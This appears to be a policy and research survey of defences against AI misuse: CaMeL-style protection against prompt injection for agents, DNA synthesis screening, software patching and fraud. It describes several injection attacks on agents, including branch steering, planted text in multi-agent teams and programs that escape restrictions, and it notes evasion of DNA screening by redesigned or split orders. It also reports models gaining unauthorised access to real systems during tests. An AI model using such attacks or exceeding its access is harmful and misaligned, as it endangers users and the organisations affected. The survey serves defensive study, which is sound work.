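Garby and colleagues used the 16 banking tasks to separate the effect of the policies from that of the two-model split. With the policies off, CaMeL completed 67% of task runs on GPT-5.2 and 71% on a second model. With the policies on, it completed 37.5% on both. Across the two models, five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded without policies and none of 588 with them. The policies therefore accounted for much of CaMeL's loss in task completion but blocked few additional attacks. They blocked few partly because, in about two-thirds of the benchmark's banking cases, the attacker wants an action that an honest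 plan would never include, and the split alone is normally enough to stop that. A real attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on the other third.

According to Garby and colleagues, two injections counted as successes in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Debenedetti and colleagues had said that CaMeL isn't meant to prevent such cases, because the agent did what the user asked. The other counted only because the scoring treated a hotel review quoted word for word as a successful attack.

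Newer models also resist the fixed attacks better without added defenses. In a version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1, 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from the zero that CaMeL is becoming unnecessary, because a large public contest produced successful injections against every leading model tested.

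### When the plan depends on the data

The planner has to write the whole program before the agent has read anything. This works for a request such as "pay the bill in this file", where the steps are obvious in advance. It works badly when the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another step, for example because a checkout page requires it to log in, which is a helpful instruction even though it also comes from a third party.

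*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need any replanning. It introduced 60 longer tasks that all require it, and CaMeL's completion rate dropped severely on them. The drop in task completion that CaMeL causes on AgentDojo may therefore understate the drop in everyday use.

Vague requests are also the most dangerous for an unprotected agent. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. When the user just told the agent to do whatever was on a to-do list, the fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with between 43% and 64% for more specific requests.

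A planner can write a program that gets around the restriction. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In Garby and colleagues' tests, the planner sometimes wrote a program that could call any tool the file named. Control-flow integrity still held formally, since every action was on a path in the program, but the program allowed almost anything. With the policies off, attacks on this task succeeded twice.

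CaMeL reduces task completion less when the model is better at planning. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A stronger model can write a plan with branches for more of the things that might go wrong.

### Screens and teams of agents

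Many agents now operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents. Because the planner can't see the screen, it has to plan for every state the screen is likely to be in. The planner's average program grew from 52 lines on AgentDojo to 213, with about 40 branches, many of which the agent never used.

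The test covered 109 tasks that an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete when unprotected. With CaMeL, the agent completed 28% of them on the first attempt and 57% when allowed five attempts. The protected system used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected one.

The guarantee is also weaker for these agents. A policy can judge a call that sends an email to a named person, but it can't judge a click at a certain point without knowing what is on the screen there. Foerster and colleagues therefore ran the system without policies. In an attack they call branch steering, a misleading advertisement could make the reader report something false and so push the agent down a branch that the planner had written for another purpose. Attack images also worked, even when a second model checked the reader's interpretation of the screen. The attacker could not add an action to the plan, but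 could send the agent to a website of their choice.

CaMeL has another gap when agents work in teams. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each running CaMeL without policies, in which a coordinator delegates work to the other two. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. Text planted in the applicant database reached the coordinator as untrusted data, and the coordinator copied it into its message to the email agent. That agent treats the coordinator as its user, so it mistook the planted text for part of a trusted request and also sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

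The remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately and keep the tags attached to the data. Across the five models, attacks in the team version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent ran CaMeL independently, and never with the separate channels.

### Simpler rules and ordinary permissions

An operator who doesn't want to build an interpreter can restrict which abilities an agent has at the same time. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". An agent that lacks any one of the three cannot be tricked into leaking secrets to a stranger. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, covered in Willison's series *Prompt injection* (2025), broadens the third element to include any action that changes something. Under this rule, an agent may have two of the three elements but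 needs human supervision if it has all of them.

These rules are easy to understand and check because they depend on a list of tools, not on tracking every value. But they are coarse. The agent could not send Bob his document unsupervised, because the task involves private files, notes that others can edit, and email. CaMeL allows the task under conditions. The original trifecta covers only leaks, so an agent with no private data and no way to send messages could still delete files on a stranger's instructions.

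Progent, another of the systems that Ma and colleagues tested, instead restricts an agent's tool calls to those the user's request seems to need, and updates the restrictions as the work goes on. It reduced the share of tasks completed by at most seven percentage points. On GPT-4o-mini, the rewritten attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, compared with 52.4% with no defence. Many operators may prefer this balance to CaMeL's, although Progent does not offer the same guarantee.

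Coding agents commonly combine permissions with a sandbox. A practitioner's blog post, *Out-of-Band Prompt Injection Defences* (2026), argues that OpenAI's Codex command-line tool already follows the same principle as CaMeL, with a sandbox, approval requests and hooks (checks that run at set points in the agent's work). In both, ordinary software enforces the limits from outside the model. But a sandbox does not by itself separate trusted from untrusted text. If one model both reads a stranger's file and chooses the next command, text planted in the file can still direct anything the agent does inside the sandbox.

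### Writing the policies

Somebody has to write a policy for every tool that could do harm, and update it as tools and staff change. Debenedetti and colleagues list this among CaMeL's main limitations. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, admits he still hasn't fully mastered the permission system of Amazon's cloud service, and he is nervous about any design that makes ordinary users think about policies.

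Under a cautious policy, the user must also approve more actions, and people who see many approval requests start to agree without reading them. A tired user would approve a mistake like the one in the example above, where the document goes to the wrong contact.

CaMeL's policies cannot express some rules, because each policy checks one tool call as it happens. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or escalated before the agent finishes, a rule that no single call breaks. Their extension checks each whole program before it runs and returns faulty ones to the planner for correction. It can also reject safe programs, because it has to simplify loops.

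The 2026 work on CaMeL so far consists mostly of research prototypes. Google has released code for CaMeL, and Microsoft has released code for FIDES, a related design in which the planner chooses one step at a time without seeing what the tools return. Li and colleagues judged that nearly all the defences they tested, including CaMeL, were "still far from real-world deployment". Some of the follow-up research is not independent. Ilia Shumailov, who worked on the original paper and is now at a company called AI Sequrity, co-wrote the studies of screen-reading agents and of teams.

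### Malicious users and faulty isolation

CaMeL protects users from third parties, but it does not protect anyone from the user, because it treats the user's request as trustworthy by design. If a criminal asks for a program that breaks into a hospital's network, only the planner's refusal training and any classifiers around it can stop the request, and the interpreter will carry out whatever plan results. The operator can forbid certain tools to everyone, but a policy that checks where a value came from will not block a value the criminal typed.

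Isolation of any kind also has to be set up correctly. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the test systems, which were supposed to be closed, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet. No planted instruction was involved. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. It now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards.

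## DNA synthesis screening: stopping harm after the model has answered

CaMeL does not prevent a malicious user from getting a usable answer. Once the user has one, only people and organisations outside the AI system can stop the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most defences against misuse belong there. Companies that make DNA to order are a good test of this argument, because someone who wants to build a virus from a computer file has to get the physical material from somewhere.

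### What a model cannot see

A phishing email looks like any other email. It may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, but the harm is in the attachment, which the model writing the email never receives. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, including honest marketing.

They make the same point about biology, where most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about bioengineering in general. Disinformation doesn't have to be false. Research they cite found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A user could ask a model for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context afterwards.

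None of these examples involves a jailbreak, so making refusals more robust would not help. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defending the places where attackers use a model's output, for example with email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also favour reviewing accounts afterwards, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests together and sometimes at the attack itself. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

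O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, that finding the best place takes skill, and that blanket statements excluding either the model or its surroundings are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say only that defences must be "primarily" outside the model and do not call refusal training useless.

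People still disagree about how often a request reveals its purpose. A request for a complete nerve agent recipe needs little context to judge, but anyone might ask for a persuasive email. The results from Anthropic's classifiers support O'Keefe's view, because the classifiers stopped most attempts to get detailed weapons instructions while refusing very little ordinary traffic. But Fable 5 launched with nearly all of biology blocked, much as Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted for a developer who wants to be sure of preventing misuse.

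Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Refusals are easy to remove from open-weight models, so a well-funded attacker blocked by restrictions on closed models at worst has to run a slightly weaker model on their own computers. This argument applies even to plainly harmful requests.

Rescorla asks how far a lack of knowledge keeps people from making weapons and how much of that knowledge a model can supply. In one experiment, two physicists with doctorates designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published literature, but nuclear material is much harder to get than a design. Many starting materials for chemical and biological weapons are easy to get, and the laboratory work is a greater obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor stressed in 2024 that the information was already online and that the practical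 steps were the hard part. Rescorla cites evidence that models can now outperform experts on questions about laboratory technique. Models may therefore help more with the practical steps than Narayanan and Kapoor assumed, and if so, controls on materials matter more.

### How a supplier checks an order

Biologists often order DNA online instead of copying it from an organism. Each order is a sequence of nucleotides, the four chemical units written as A, C, G and T. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes the usual check, in which software compares the order with a large database and flags it if the closest match is a known sequence of concern, such as part of a dangerous virus. The supplier can then examine the order and ask the customer what it is for.

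Suppliers can also check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. This may catch a dangerous order that the sequence-screening software misses, if the customer's identity or stated use is implausible. It does not replace the sequence check, because someone at a respected laboratory could misuse an order.

A DNA supplier is a narrower point of control than a chat model. A user can reword a prompt, translate it or present it as fiction, but a supplier makes exactly the letters in the order, whatever the customer says about them. Although there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences of 50 letters, far too many to list, an attacker needs one that works in a living cell, which rules out most of the changes they could make.

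DNA suppliers also have more time to review requests. A chat model answers within seconds, and a user whose jailbreak fails can try again immediately. A DNA order takes time to make and deliver, so a person can review it if it is flagged, and the customer has provided payment details and an address. Unlike removing biological knowledge from a model, screening orders leaves researchers free to ask questions.

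### Sequences redesigned with AI

Many DNA sequences carry instructions for building proteins, and proteins with quite different sequences can have similar shapes and functions. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used open-source AI software to redesign proteins of concern, then tested whether the results could evade four companies' screening tools. The tools could not reliably detect the redesigned versions, because they check for similarity to known sequences and the redesign had removed much of it.

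The researchers and the companies then updated the tools. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the team's earlier report, found that the updated tools detected an average of 97% of the redesigned sequences that were most likely to work. Some of the about 3% that still passed may be harmless, because the team used computer predictions to judge whether a sequence would work and did not make the proteins.

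*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which an attacker redesigns a protein and also orders the DNA in short pieces. The researchers cut 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 fragments of various lengths, and did the same with 1,036 harmless sequences. A sequence counted as detected if the tool flagged any of its fragments. Two of the four tools still worked well on fragments of about 50 nucleotides without further changes. Of the other two, one missed many dangerous sequences and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

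They scored the tools with Matthews correlation coefficient, which penalises both kinds of mistake:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{tp \times tn - fp \times fn}{\sqrt{(tp+fp)(tp+fn)(tn+fp)(tn+fn)}}$$

Here tp and fn are the numbers of dangerous sequences that the tool flags and misses, and tn and fp are the numbers of harmless sequences that it passes and flags. A perfect tool scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. On a test with 100 dangerous and 100 harmless sequences, a tool that gets 90 of each right scores 0.8, and one that gets 75 of each right scores 0.5. On 50-nucleotide fragments, the four tools ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. The choice of tool therefore makes a large difference, although these scores do not translate directly into error rates because the real test had far more dangerous sequences than harmless ones.

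The sample also favoured the tools because it included only sequences that at least three of the four had already flagged at full length. The test therefore provides little evidence about sequences that had escaped detection. Several of the researchers work for companies that make or use screening software, which gave them access to the tools but also a stake in the results.

Attackers can adapt to screening software, as they can to jailbreak filters. Wittmann and colleagues combined two ways of evading it, but they did not keep redesigning sequences in response to what the updated tools missed. For now, evasion is difficult because a protein that differs enough to escape detection may no longer work. A laboratory study they cite, which used harmless proteins, suggests that the design software tested may not be able to produce proteins that both escape detection and work. They expect detection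 to get worse as that software improves, and no tool that predicts a sequence's function directly is ready for use.

### Binding and voluntary rules

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national policy that makes screening a condition of federal research funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that campaigns for such rules, sets out the main requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

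The US standards agency, NIST, will verify the screening software and test it with simulated attacks. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy replaces the 2024 *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from the White House science office (OSTP). That framework also tied screening to federal funding but relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

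As of December 2026, most of these requirements have not taken effect. The government is introducing them in stages, and they apply in full from October 2027. Screening remains voluntary in the United States for buyers without federal funding. The health department's guidance, which ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening* summarises, recommends checks on sequences and customers but is not binding. NTI wants a single law covering every supplier, based on two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197.

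The UK, the EU and New Zealand have also put forward guidance or legislation, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, but they cannot take effect unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt them. American policy may have more influence abroad than British or EU policy. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

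### Suppliers and machines outside the rules

An attacker needs only one supplier that screens badly or not at all. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2026) describes a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered DNA from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped fragments sufficient to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Membership of the industry's screening consortium made little difference, since 12 of the 13 members tested shipped the fragments. Better software alone would not have fixed this, because the checks on the customer also failed.

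Monrad and colleagues (2026) at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio set three goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

A simple calculation shows why this uncertainty matters. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and each stops 90% of dangerous orders. The chance that a dangerous order gets past a supplier chosen at random is

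$$1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$$

If an attacker needs three such orders and chooses a supplier at random each time, the chance that all three get through is about 2%, but an attacker who knows which suppliers do not screen succeeds every time. The new US policy makes it harder to conceal which suppliers do not screen, because federally funded laboratories need to know which ones are certified.

Screening can also miss orders that are split up. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("US issues new rules on synthetic DNA"), a Chinese report on the policy, Wang (2026) quotes Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who warns that someone could obtain a dangerous sequence as many short pieces from different suppliers. Each supplier sees only part of the order, much as a chat filter checks only part of a harmful task spread over several accounts. Lowering the minimum length for screening would catch more of these orders, but it would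 also increase false positives, because a very short piece of a dangerous virus may also occur in harmless organisms.

Benchtop machines let laboratories make DNA without an outside supplier. James Diggans, who worked on the screening studies, said in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that manufacturers could vet buyers. The US policy requires federally funded buyers' new machines to refuse any job that verified screening software has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use.

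Many older machines have no such lock. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says in Wang's report that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy these machines back or offer trade-ins, but does not require either. Gronvall adds that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. Screening therefore covers one important route to a dangerous pathogen but leaves others open.

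### Repairing software

A cyberattack needs no ingredients that a supplier could refuse to deliver. The main defence outside the model is to fix software flaws before anyone exploits them, but AI now finds flaws much faster than people fix them. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with its models. The security firm VulnCheck, which did the review, counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the people who maintain the software.

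Only about 4% of the total had been marked fixed. If maintainers kept the same pace, fixing the rest would take about 22 times as long as fixing the first 217. The pace may improve, since many reports were probably recent and a fix may take time to appear in the ledger. But finding flaws is no longer the slowest step.

A maintainer has to confirm the report, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else. Some maintainers already receive several reports of the same flaw from researchers using AI, according to Rescorla. Once the fix is published, users have to install it, and until they do, attackers can work backwards from it, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.

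Restricting a new model to defenders gives them a limited head start. Suppose the head start is 180 days, a maintainer takes 60 days to fix a flaw, and users take 30 to install the update. The repair is then complete with 90 days to spare. But if a backlog keeps the maintainer from starting for five months, the repair is complete on about day 240, two months after attackers get a model that can find the same flaw.

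Mozilla reported that Anthropic's Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and a Mozilla engineer argues that AI will eventually find every flaw because the number of flaws is finite. Rescorla thinks this may happen in the long run but expects attackers to stay ahead for some time. Mozilla had early access to Mythos, but most software projects did not.

Developers could also rewrite old programs in languages such as Rust, which prevent some common memory errors. This used to be too expensive for most software. In 2026, the developers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, used Anthropic's Fable to move it from Zig to Rust in less than two weeks. However, people cannot easily review so much new code, so Rescorla considers it an open question whether such rewrites make software more secure. Rescorla would start with hospitals, power, water and transport, along with widely used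 open-source software.

### Persuasion and fraud

Many harms involve no intermediary like a DNA supplier, because the model's output goes straight to the person it is meant to influence. The table combines examples from Narayanan and Kapoor and from Rescorla.

| Harm | Where defenders can act | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses | The email itself may look ordinary |
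| Fraud with a cloned voice or face | Technology that verifies who is calling | Few people have it, and victims often act in a hurry |
| Disinformation | Labels that show where genuine pictures and recordings came from | Most devices and browsers do not support them |
| Sexual images made without consent | Large platforms that create or share images | Users can go to other sites or run an open-weight model |

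Rescorla describes a mother who paid $15,000 after a scammer used a deepfake to pose as her daughter and claim to be in legal trouble. People normally recognise relatives by face and voice, and AI can now copy both from short samples. Telephone networks can verify the number behind some calls, but this does not help when a caller says they have lost their phone and are using someone else's.

Disinformation is even harder to stop. Software for detecting AI-generated pictures makes many mistakes. People can remove the hidden watermarks that some image generators add, and open-weight models don't have to add them. Rescorla therefore thinks labeling genuine content is more practical. A camera can add a digital signature to each picture, and editing software can add another whenever someone changes the picture.

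Few devices do this so far, and messaging apps often remove the labels. An attacker who extracts the key from one camera could also sign fakes. Even a perfect system would not stop the kind of disinformation that most worries Narayanan and Kapoor. A genuine photograph keeps its valid signature when someone adds a misleading caption, and no label can show that a true statement is persuading people of something false.

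### Who pays

Defences outside the model often put more of the burden on the people who run them than on AI developers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that everyone now has to question whether a realistic video is genuine. They think developers should bear some of this burden because developers profit from the beneficial uses, but know of no legal tool that would make them do so. As a first step, they would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse.

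Screening costs DNA suppliers money, which puts companies that screen at a disadvantage against those that don't. NTI notes that the US policy reduces this disadvantage but does not remove it, because suppliers with only private customers have little reason to screen. NIST has to write the standards and run the tests without guaranteed funding. Esvelt expects the policy to create a lot of work for biosafety staff at research institutions. In software, much of the burden falls on small open-source projects with very limited budgets, and Rescorla suggests that governments help fund them.

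An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that governments should start with the harm they want to prevent, then identify everyone who could help prevent it. AI companies cannot do this alone, because they lack some of the expertise and are not independent. The essay compares a narrow focus on models to the response to Hurricane Katrina, when the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood-control system although the broken levee was only one cause of the deaths. Weakened public services and other failing infrastructure also contributed.

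Gronvall makes a similar argument about biology. She regards DNA screening as necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would save lives in a pandemic whether it began with an attack, an accident or a natural outbreak.
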